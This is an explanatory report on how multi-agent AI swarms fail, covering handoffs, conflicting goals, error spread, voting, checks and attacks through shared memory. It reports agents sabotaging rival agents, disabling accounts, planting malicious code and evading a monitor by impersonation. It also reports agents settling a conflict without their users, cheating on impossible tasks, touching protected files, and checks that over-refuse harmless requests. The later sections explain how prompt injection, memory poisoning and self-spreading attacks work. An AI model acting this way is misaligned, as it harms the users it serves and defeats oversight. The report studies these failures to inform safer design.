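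Handoffs can also cause needless stops. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested agents on bank compliance checks. If a summary omits that a customer's date of birth differs from that of a politician with the same name, the orchestrator flags an innocent person. Omitting a company's hidden owner has the opposite effect, and the orchestrator fails to flag a real problem. With an orchestrator and subagents, a mid-sized open model lost 22 of 26 such facts that had to cross two handoffs, while the stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18. This suggests that better models write better summaries, but Sol, which is newer than gpt-4.1-mini, often dropped users' restrictions.

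### When every agent meets its target and the group fails

Even a brief that arrives intact can set the wrong target. Let *U* measure how well the group achieves what the person wants, and let *u_i* be the measure assigned to agent *i*. Raising every *u_i* is sure to raise *U* only if *U* depends on nothing else and increases with each of them. Usually it also depends on something that no agent has to look after. Call this *r*, so that

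*U* = *F*(*u_1*, …, *u_n*, *r*).

If every *u_i* rises but *r* worsens enough, *U* falls.

In an invented example, a web service takes 100 milliseconds to answer each request and uses 8 GB of memory. Its owner wants it to be faster and, if possible, cheaper. The orchestrator asks one agent to speed up repeated requests and another to cut memory use to 7 GB.

The first agent adds a cache, a store of recent answers. Requests that the cache can answer now take 10 milliseconds. Other requests take 110 milliseconds, because the service first searches the cache and later saves the new answer. The cache uses 6 GB and handles 80% of requests. The second agent then frees 1.5 GB elsewhere and shrinks the cache to 0.5 GB, so it holds fewer answers and handles only 5% of requests.

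| | At the start | After caching | After the memory cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a cached request | no cache | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Memory used | 8 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| Requests answered from the cache | 0% | 80% | 5% |
| Average time per request | 100 ms | 30 ms | 105 ms |

Both agents have met their targets, and the service is slower than before anyone touched it. If *h* is the share of requests answered from the cache, the average time in milliseconds is

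10*h* + 110(1 − *h*) = 110 − 100*h*.

The cache therefore helps only when *h* is above 10%. Here *h* corresponds to *r*, and neither agent was responsible for it.

Someone needed to measure average response time again after the second agent's change. Judging the first agent by this better measure would not have been enough, because it would have passed with an average of 30 milliseconds on the day it finished.

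Anthropic saw something similar when it had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a speed unsuited to human players, even though agents running on newer models merged most of their proposed code changes into the shared project. A manager might easily have counted those merges as progress. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

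### Three Claude instances and one codebase

Assignments can also directly contradict each other. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic started three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines. It told each to migrate the same Python backend, the server side of an application, to a different programming language. None of the agents knew about the others at first. They had four hours in each episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

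All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

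Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic reports the turf war as a consistent result across models but gives no separate rate for sabotage, so readers cannot tell how much damage came before each truce. The figures also do not show how many runs left a working backend.

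At most one of the three orders could be carried out in full. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the conflict themselves with a tournament to see which language performed best. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the codebase to the Rust agent and gave up on what their users had asked for. The Rust agent had expected Rust to win such a contest and reasoned that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

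### Whether a truce serves the people who gave the orders

Ending the sabotage is good for all three users. But no user had agreed to choose the language by tournament, and speed may not have been what they cared about. One might have wanted TypeScript because the company's programmers already know it, and a contest based on speed would ignore that reason even if the agents ran it fairly.

The tournament produces useful information and is better than an endless conflict, which leaves nobody with a working backend. But the agents could have run the comparison and given the results to their users. A truce serves the users best when the agents stop making changes, restore what they damaged and refer the contradiction to someone with the authority to resolve it.

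The same applies in a swarm with a single user. If two subagents discover that their assignments conflict and compromise without reporting it, the orchestrator gets no sign that it divided the work badly. The user may receive a compromise between two goals without knowing there was a choice to make. Anthropic warns that the benefits of autonomy come with a loss of corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let the people in charge correct or stop it. An agreement among agents can reduce corrigibility even when every agent behaves politely.

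### Why "keep trying" is dangerous when a task may be impossible

Persistence makes sense on a hard task because the next attempt may succeed. On an impossible task, like many of those in ExploitGym, agents can pass only by cheating or changing the task.

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of finding a way to cheat. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts finds a way is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is the same if ten agents make ten attempts each, and if they share messages, all ten can use what one agent discovers. Telling the agents to keep trying adds attempts without increasing the chance of honest success.

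Asking a model whether it would cheat is a poor safeguard. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, yet it cheated in 86% of 120 episodes with impossible coding tasks. *CheatBench* (2026) found that telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating substantially but does not reliably prevent it. It also cautions that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what is expected, so some of the cheating in these tests may be a confused attempt to give the user something.

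Long effort is not the only cause of cheating either. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy. If models cheated only after a long struggle, the harder tasks should have produced more cheating.

Agents do better when giving up is a valid answer. In Plancraft, a Minecraft crafting test, some goals are impossible with the materials provided, and an agent succeeds on these by identifying them as impossible. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) tested several single-agent and multi-agent systems on Plancraft, and all of them recognised all 20 impossible goals. This is encouraging, although fixed crafting recipes make impossibility much easier to establish than in software or research.

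An agent may wrongly give up on its goal. In a separate Plancraft run, an agent turned its only log into charcoal and then declared its goal impossible. It could have reached the goal by making planks from the log instead.

A permitted way to give up therefore has four requirements. The scoring must rank a justified report of failure above a false success, or an agent optimizing its score has little to lose by cheating. The agent should have to show what it tried and what blocked it, because otherwise it could also give up to avoid hard work. Someone must be responsible for reading the report. In July, some of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a person but saw no obvious way to reach one. The orchestrator must also not give the same impossible job to a new subagent, because then the report would only lead to another attempt.

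Sun and colleagues tested what a handoff must contain for the next agent to respect a stop. They restored four pieces of information to damaged handoffs: an explicit label saying that work must stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it, and a safe alternative for the meantime. With all four restored, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. It was 7.0% when only the label was left out, and 0% when any one of the other three was left out. So the label did the most to prevent forbidden actions. The other details still matter because someone has to know how the work can resume.

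### Contracts, tests, plans and human checkpoints

A subtask contract states what a subagent must deliver and what it may not do. Anthropic concluded from its research system that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) adds terms for timeouts and failures, and a rule that delegation cannot expand an agent's privileges. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a delegation can also expire after a set time or allow only a fixed number of further handoffs.

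For the payment service, such a contract might allow changes only to the retry code and require fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 with no increase in double charges. It would also name the person to ask before an interruption and say what to do if the target cannot be met. This would have prevented the earlier mistake, provided the orchestrator had understood the request.

That first reading is a weak point. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had an orchestrator list each of the user's requirements as an exact quotation, with a condition that ordinary code could check. In the main tests, which used the small model Qwen3-8B, violations remained, but they disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list, so the remaining errors had come from the orchestrator's list. Quoting also cannot capture requirements the user never wrote down, and an open-ended goal leaves many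 of them unsaid. Even "buy me new shoes", as Anthropic points out, implies a size and a budget.

Acceptance tests check whether a subagent's work meets its contract. Where ordinary code can be used for these tests, it works better than a language model. In the same experiment by Chen and colleagues, code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model reviewing the same runs caught 59.0%. Code works for counting double charges but not for judging whether a service is reliable enough for the holidays. The cache example also shows that testing each part is not enough. The combined result needs its own test, repeated whenever a later change could undo an earlier success.

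A shared plan lets the agents see what their work is for. The agent cutting memory might have left the cache alone if it had known that speed came first. But a plan only helps if it is right, and it has to stay close to the original request. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss in a chain of handoffs came from summarising earlier summaries, and that writing each summary from the full record removed that loss. Important limits can also vanish when an agent's context window fills up, so Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, suggest "pinning" safety instructions to keep them in view.

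Human checkpoints are most useful before agents take an irreversible action or reinterpret the goal, but they interrupt the work. When Chen and colleagues tried an automatic check on the orchestrator's list of requirements, it refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. A person who had to review that many false alarms would probably start approving them without reading.

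Xu and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which actions need a check. The first, which compared every action with the user's original request, reduced violations in every configuration and lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed permissions down the chain of agents, and each agent could only keep or narrow them. It stopped every violation but blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the task required, because the delegating agents did not foresee what their workers would need. The first method is better, but it is less clear how well it would work with real people, because the main tests automatically approved every request for confirmation.

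### AutoSwarm as a current attempt

AutoSwarm, which Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong released in October 2026, combines several of these measures. A planning model first chooses a team and decides who supervises whom. Supervisors then divide the job into "task units". Each unit records its scope, the responsible agent, the expected result, the acceptance criteria and the larger objective it serves.

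A unit moves from ready to in progress, then to review, and finally to done. Another agent, normally the supervisor, reviews the result. Work that depends on a unit can begin only after the unit's result meets its conditions and passes this review. In symbols, unit *g* counts as accepted when

*a*(*g*) = *C*(*g*) ∧ *R*(*g*),

where *C* means that the output and evidence meet the stated conditions, *R* means that the reviewer approves, and ∧ means "and".

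A unit of work can also end in failure or cancellation. Other agents must not then treat its output as an accepted result, and the supervisor must find a replacement, change the plan or close that branch. This gives a subagent a recognised way to fail, though the supervisor can still order another attempt.

On 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm raised the pass rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over a single agent, depending on the model. A 15-point gain is only three more tasks passed per run. AutoSwarm also used several copies of the agent it was compared with, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. With one of the models, MiniMax-M3, the swarm passed far more tests of new features. But even with acceptance conditions in place, it modified protected files more often than the single agent, and slightly fewer of its runs preserved everything that had worked before.

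The Plancraft results help to separate the effects of the contracts and the reviews. Each system attempted 117 problems once.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without explicit contracts | 70.1% |
| Independent agents that send no messages | 70.1% |
| AutoSwarm without supervisors' reviews | 61.5% |
| Single agent | 60.7% |
| Orchestrator with three subagents | 48.7% |

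AutoSwarm solved 15 fewer problems without the reviews and five fewer without the contracts. On this evidence, checking the work matters more than specifying it in detail. Chance could easily produce a five-problem gap in a single run, and AutoSwarm's lead over independent agents is also only five problems. The ordinary orchestrator did worse than a single agent, much as Kim and colleagues found on their Minecraft planning game.

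### When the goal changes during the work

All of these tests had fixed goals. In open-ended work, the agents often learn something that changes what the person should want. Suppose the payment swarm finds that most failures come from an outside bank. Better retry code would then achieve little, and the main question becomes whether to pay for a second bank, which only the company can decide.

AutoSwarm partly addresses this by cancelling a unit's earlier acceptance when someone revises its requirements, then sending the unit back for assessment with its existing output. But someone must first notice that the goal has changed and work out which units this affects. An agent improving the retry code can keep passing its tests after its work has lost most of its value, because its contract still describes the old goal. The team is also fixed before work begins, so AutoSwarm can reassign its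 members but cannot recruit a specialist in bank contracts.

Checking actions against the original request stops agents from rewriting the user's wishes, but it also blocks changes the user has approved unless someone updates the request. The company would need to keep a current version that only authorised people can change, and send it to every agent. Agents already at work would have to pause and compare their briefs with the new version.

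Some results of the old goal will outlast the change. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several, including follow-up jobs an agent has scheduled and data it has kept after its task ended. The company can cancel a scheduled job it knows about, but it cannot take back an email an agent has sent to every customer promising that payments will work over the holidays.

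## How errors spread from agent to agent

A swarm with the right goal can still make a bad decision if one agent gets a fact wrong and the others rely on it. Suppose the payment company is in New York, and the log reader finds that most failures occur at about 2 a.m. but hasn't checked which time zone the logs use.

| Stage | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Log reader's note | "Failures seem to cluster around 2 a.m., if the logs use local time. Not checked." | Nothing |
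| Orchestrator's summary | "Failures cluster around 2 a.m." | The condition, and the warning that nobody had checked it |
| Shared file | "Known cause: the 2 a.m. database backup." | The difference between a coincidence and a cause |
| Final decision | Move the backup to 5 a.m. and close the investigation. | Any reason to look further |

The logs actually use UTC, so in winter the failures come at 9 p.m. New York time, when many customers are shopping. The backup is unrelated to the failures. No agent invented anything. The orchestrator shortened a note, and the database agent added a correct backup schedule.

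The mistake also seems better supported as it spreads. If three agents read the shared file and mention the backup in their own reports, the orchestrator receives several matching reports, although only one agent looked at the logs.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a group whose agents worked one after another to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the group settled on a confident figure. For *AgentAsk* (2025), annotators examined the messages between agents in 824 run logs and traced most errors to agents that did their own part inaccurately or passed it on incompletely. That description covers almost any mistake, so the audit does not show how much harm the handoffs alone did.

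### From a chain to a network

If each handoff preserves a statement correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the statement stays correct through *n* handoffs with probability *p^n*. Over 20 handoffs, that probability is about 82% when *p* is 99% and about 36% when *p* is 95%.

The formula assumes that a mistake stays once an agent has made it, which is too pessimistic if later agents can repair it. Let *e* be the chance that a handoff spoils a true statement and *c* the chance that it corrects a false one. If *T_n* is the chance that the statement is true after *n* handoffs, then

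*T_{n+1}* = (1 − *e*)*T_n* + *c*(1 − *T_n*).

With *e* at 1% and *c* at 10%, the statement has about a 92% probability of being true after 20 handoffs. In longer chains, this probability levels off at *c*/(*c* + *e*), or about 91%, while *p^n* keeps falling towards zero.

Whether the next agent can repair an error depends on what it can see. An agent that receives only "Failures cluster around 2 a.m." has little reason to ask about time zones, so *c* is close to zero and the pessimistic formula applies. An agent that can open the original logs is much more likely to repair the error.

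*From Spark to Fire* (2026) applies similar reasoning to groups in which agents read the work of several others, and treats an error much like an infection. While errors are still rare, they multiply if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Here *β* is the rate at which an error passes from one agent to another that reads its work, *δ* is the rate at which agents recover, and *ρ*(*A*) measures how densely the group is connected. When all *n* agents read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is *n* − 1. If *β* were 5% and *δ* were 30%, an error would die out among five agents, where *βρ*(*A*) is 0.20, but spread among ten, where it is 0.45. A larger group in which all agents read each other can therefore contain errors less well, even if each agent is as careful as before.

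In the paper's experiments, errors spread through the whole group faster when messages passed through a central agent than when the group was decentralised. An orchestrator that repeats a mistake can send it to every subagent at once.

### Catalogues of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) made an early catalogue of how groups of agents fail. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 run records, then built a collection of more than 1,600 labelled records from seven software frameworks. The failures fall into three groups. Some are faults in the system's design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification. Others come from agents working at cross purposes, for example by ignoring each other's input. The rest come from poor checking of the result.

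Cemri and colleagues studied models including GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the rates they reported for each type of failure are now mainly of historical interest. Their categories have remained more useful, and later researchers compare their own categories with them.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context. This setup prevents some of the old failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, but allows new ones, such as teammates never discovering an agent's useful ability.

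*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on earlier research and on failures that developers reported on GitHub. It found that 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in the 2025 catalogue. When the researchers inspected 50 of these cases individually, the share was 78%, and the two methods gave different results for 14 of the 50. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the 2025 catalogue clearly misses many of the problems that arise when people build and maintain these systems. That catalogue is still more detailed on coordination between agents.

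A catalogue of errors helps stop them from spreading because it shows where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue to three places for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. In the payment example, a check at the handoff could have kept the warning about the time zone, and a check on the finished work could have counted failures after the backup moved.

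### Error growth under different structures

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold in decentralised groups and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the run records, so they don't mean that independent groups give 17 times as many wrong answers.

The differences in final results are much smaller. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent groups on 37.0%, and groups under an orchestrator on 46.3%. Independent groups therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, while orchestrated groups failed at almost the same rate as single agents.

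A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps explain why 17.2 cannot be an ordinary ratio of failure rates. Suppose a job has *n* independent parts, each goes wrong with probability *p*, and any error ruins the whole job. The job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *np*. An orchestrator that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers this limit to *n*(1 − *d*)*p*. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, so errors of this kind could have raised the failure rate at most fourfold.

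Their rates for particular mistakes are more useful to someone designing a swarm.

| Mistake | Baseline | Independent agents | Decentralised group | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself or its own premises | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Small calculation errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitting facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
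| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator helped most with omissions. Results were worse when its subagents could also message each other directly, with calculation errors at 26.4% and misunderstandings at 12.4%. Together with *From Spark to Fire*, these results suggest that a central agent can contain errors or spread them, depending on whether it checks what it receives.

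The agents in the independent groups worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. No independent checking took place, so the groups' poor results are not evidence against it. The 2026 experiments described below use newer models than these tests, but they address different questions and do not repeat the comparison.

### Votes and shared blind spots

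Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three agents are, which has probability

10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 0.8^5 ≈ 0.94.

When five agents make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. If the errors are independent but each agent is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.

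Copies of one model probably make errors that are neither fully independent nor identical. Suppose every copy gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and on the rest each copy is independently right 89% of the time. Each copy is still about 80% accurate overall. A vote among five copies is about 89% accurate, and adding more copies can't raise that above 90%.

A related formula applies when agents estimate a quantity, such as next month's failed payments, and the orchestrator averages their estimates. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If every estimate has variance *s*², the average of *n* estimates has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The group is therefore worth

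*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. With *r* at 0.1, 100 agents count as about nine. A thousand count as 9.9, and the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is ten. For votes the formula is only a rough guide, since the result also depends on how the shared mistakes are distributed.

Several of Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model can be far from independent. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In another test, agents could make anything they considered impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

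These are mostly similarities in what the agents chose to do, so they do not give a value for *r*. Anthropic also expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and do not all run on Claude. But a developer who starts 100 copies with the same prompt has little reason to treat them as 100 separate opinions, and the copies could share bad behaviour as well as mistaken facts.

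### False reports and missing facts

In Anthropic's test with a lying scout, described earlier, the listener had a fair chance of catching the lies because the four scouts' reports overlapped. A false report would eventually contradict an honest one during the 10 to 15 decisions in each run. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules: trust every report, or ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule, though a real attacker could be harder to catch than a scripted scout that lies at a fixed rate.

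Another test measured the opposite weakness. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. To choose correctly, the group needed agents to recognise that their private information mattered, and needed the others to believe it over the apparent consensus.

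Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Most of these groups had enough information among their members to choose correctly but failed to use it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar case, in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared.

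Telling agents to be more sceptical could help with the liar but would make it harder for one agent with the decisive fact to persuade the others. Telling them to be more trusting would have the reverse effect. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but also protect a lone witness. Agents could attach the evidence for each claim, so that others can judge the claim without relying on how many agents agree with it. In the payment example, the log reader would attach the log entries.

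### The claim that adding agents makes errors permanent

Shehata and Li (2026) claim in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* that in some swarms each additional agent entrenches an error further, until the chance of a wrong result reaches 100%. The claim covers only swarms whose models strongly favour answers from their own model family.

Shehata and Li used three agents in each experiment. The first proposed an answer, the second reviewed it, and the third decided. In every run, they planted an error in the first agent's answer and then looked for it in the final one. They tested 12 combinations of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for a total of 12,804 runs. The tasks came from three benchmarks, GAIA (general research questions), MultiChallenge (long conversations) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Six of the combinations are enough to show the main pattern.

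| First agent, reviewer, decider | Error survived on GAIA | On MultiChallenge | On SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 94.0% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini, Claude, Gemini | 91.7% | 99.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini, Claude, Claude | 23.9% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Claude | 86.7% | 88.3% | 54.2% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 24.3% | 4.9% | 34.4% |
| GPT, GPT, GPT | 22.9% | 32.5% | 84.2% |

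Which agent makes the decision matters a great deal. With Gemini as the first agent and Claude as the reviewer, the reviewer caught the error in at least 96% of runs on every benchmark. But when Gemini made the decision, most of the reviews that caught the error had no effect.

It is less clear that the reason is a bias toward agents from the same model family. When Gemini was both reviewer and decider, errors from another Gemini agent survived more often than errors from GPT on all three benchmarks, which fits this explanation. But Claude showed no such bias, and three Claude agents did better on MultiChallenge than any mixed team. Using a decider from a different family did not reliably remove errors either, since Claude usually kept the error when it followed two Gemini agents.

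None of these runs can show whether adding agents increases error, because the number of agents never changed. Shehata and Li acknowledge that larger swarms still need testing. Their case for them is mathematical. Let *B* be the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, *τ* the chance that the decider keeps the error after a correct review, and *σ* the chance that it keeps the error when the reviewer has missed it. The error then survives with probability

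*μ* = *σ*(1 − *B*) + *τB*.

This formula is correct, but Shehata and Li seem to have put the wrong numbers into it. Their values of *σ* and *τ* add up to *μ* in all 36 experiments, apart from rounding, as one would expect if they had calculated both as shares of all runs. The formula needs *τ* as a share of the runs with a correct review and *σ* as a share of the rest.

With the wrong shares, the formula predicts too few surviving errors. Shehata and Li make up the difference with a "latch factor", which they interpret as evidence that related models reinforce each other's mistakes. But the factor is about 2 whenever the reviewer is right about half the time, whatever the decider does. It was 2.01 even for a team in which only 28.2% of the errors survived. With the right shares, the factor is always 1, so it provides no evidence of reinforcement.

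The paper's proof for larger swarms depends on this factor. For three Gemini agents on MultiChallenge, the paper's numbers give a long-run error rate of 103%, which is impossible.

The correction also changes the paper's conclusion that GPT-5.4's tendency to go along with a mistaken reviewer rose from 7.5% on MultiChallenge to 46.0% on SWE-bench. The reviewer missed the error much more often on SWE-bench. When it did, the decider kept the error in about 95% of cases on MultiChallenge and 91% on SWE-bench, so the tendency did not rise. However, the share of correct reviews that the decider ignored rose from 27% to 77%, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on reviewers in software work.

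Experiments that did vary the number of agents show no collapse. *SwarmSys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave exam questions to groups of GPT-4o agents. Accuracy was 74.3% with 4 agents, 77.3% with 14 and 76.5% with 32. When the agents had no roles and received work at random, accuracy was lower but still stable, between 42.9% and 44.3% at every size. All the agents ran on one model, so sharing a model family is not enough to push errors towards 100%. Kim and colleagues found a clearer decline with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did best with seven agents and worse with nine.

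Neither experiment included a planted error, so neither tests the exact case Shehata and Li describe. A direct test would vary the number of reviewers while keeping the planted error and the decider the same.

### Choosing a check

An independent check works best when the second agent sees the original evidence and answers before reading anyone else's conclusion. In the payment example, it would receive the logs instead of the summary. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar approach, using redundancy and consensus to build reliable systems. Repeated checks are good at catching random slips, such as a misread number. They are much less useful against a trap that fools every copy of the model, and they don't help if whoever makes the decision ignores the objection.

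Using models from different families is meant to deal with such traps, but a weak model's errors can outweigh the benefit of its independence. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, with fully independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right about 87% of the time, which is worse than the strongest model alone.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Under an orchestrator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Mixing therefore makes most sense when the models are about equally good and a developer has checked, on the actual task, that they make different mistakes.

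The result of a test against the outside world does not depend on the agents' opinions. The company could move the backup for one night and count the failures. If the failures still cluster at the same hour as before, the backup is probably not the cause. Kim and colleagues found that groups with built-in checking reduced factual errors most on financial analysis, by 31.4%. They attribute this to the structured numbers, which are easier to verify.

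Such a test should come first when it is easy to run and reversible, but it has to measure the right thing. Some tests are too disruptive. In July, OpenAI's agents could have tested their belief in the transcript check by submitting a calculated flag, but submitting would have ended the run. Other questions take time to answer. The company may not find out whether its service can cope with the holiday sales until they begin. Until then, independent reviews are the best check available, and the shared file should keep the label "not checked" next to anything nobody has tested.

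## Attacks through shared messages, files and memory

The mistaken note about the 2 a.m. backup spread through the payment swarm by accident, but an attacker can use the same shared file to spread hostile text. If one agent reads the text and copies it into the file, the swarm delivers it to agents the attacker could not have contacted directly.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

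Ordinary software keeps data and instructions apart. When a customer types a name into a web form, a well-built database stores it as a name, even if it looks like a command to delete every record. A language model has no such barrier. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages, files and messages into one long sequence of tokens, and the model works out its next step from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow some parts than others, but cleverly worded text can sometimes overcome this learned tendency.

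Mostafavi (2026) argues in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that natural language in these systems serves as data, program logic and communication protocol at once. A model often ignores or refuses a hostile instruction, whereas a computer reliably runs valid code, so Mostafavi overstates the danger by describing any untrusted text an agent retrieves as executable code. An attacker has only some chance of success, which the design of a swarm can raise or lower.

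An agent can do its job while distrusting web pages, but it has to place some trust in other agents, because a subagent that ignored its orchestrator would be useless. Some harnesses increase this trust by placing another agent's message where a person's request would normally appear. Training can also increase it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), notes that OpenAI believes training its models to work as subagents is an important reason they defer to other agents.

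The way a harness introduces a message also affects how far an attack spreads. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), hostile texts spread much less when agents were told that they were talking to others on a social network than when the harness simply connected two agents. Apparent agreement among peers makes agents easier to influence. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that invented opinions from a majority of peers can lead an agent to adopt a position that it rejects when asked alone, so an attacker does not need any real peers.

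### From a complaint to the database

Suppose the payment swarm includes a support agent that reads complaints but cannot access the database. An attacker sends a complaint that includes what looks like a company rule for handling a certain kind of account. The support agent summarises the complaint and copies the rule into the shared file.

The file now names the support agent as the author of the rule, and nothing shows that it came from a stranger. The next day the database agent reads the file before starting work. It has never seen the complaint, but the rule appears to come from another agent and it has permission to change accounts, so it applies the rule. A filter on incoming complaints could have stopped the attack only when the complaint arrived, and a filter on the database agent's input would have received only an ordinary note from another agent.

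A summary can also drop the warnings attached to an honest mistake, but an attacker can choose the wording most likely to be kept. The main kinds of attack differ in how long they last and what it takes to end them.

| Attack | Example in the payment swarm | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time injection | A complaint makes the support agent take one wrong action | Stopping that agent's run |
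| Memory poisoning | A false rule stays in the shared file, where agents started next week will read it | Finding and deleting the rule |
| Impersonation | Someone posts an order in the orchestrator's name | Checking who sent each message |
| Self-replicating text | A note persuades every agent that reads it to pass it on | Removing the copies faster than agents make new ones |

An attack can combine several of these. The false procedure began as an injection and became memory poisoning once the support agent saved it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes for such attacks on a system of six agents. Before the researchers added defences, 31.2% of the injections succeeded.

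### Self-copying attacks in 2024

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed how quickly an attack can spread once agents copy it to one another. The agents could process images, and each kept an album of the last ten it had received. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it with a question to the other, which saved the image. The researchers altered one image, in ways meant to be invisible to people, so that agents would keep picking it and produce a harmful sentence when they saw it.

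The researchers gave this image to one agent in a group of 256. By round 16, about 94% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence, and by round 24 more than 99% had. For comparison, the researchers also tried plain written instructions, which infected no agents.

The paper is best known for a simulation with a million agents, almost all of which produced the harmful sentence before round 32. That simulation began with the image in 1,024 albums. By the paper's formula, starting from one album would have added only about 14 rounds under ideal conditions. When half the agents ran on a different model, an image designed for both models still infected nearly all the agents.

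Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, studied written prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another. A worm from the same year spread hostile prompts by email from one user's AI assistant to another's. These early attacks worked on models much weaker than today's, and the agents in *Agent Smith* only chatted in random pairs. The attacks are good evidence that self-copying attacks are possible, but little evidence of how often one would succeed in a modern swarm.

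### Persuading agents to pass an idea on

In 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested newer models with what they call mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead an agent to spread them to others. They created these viruses by having the model Kimi K2.5 write candidate texts, measuring how well each one spread, and having the model rewrite the most successful.

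In one set of tests, six agents shared a programming project for 30 turns each. The researchers infected one agent with an idea through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, and allowed it only to send messages. Another model then read the agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea.

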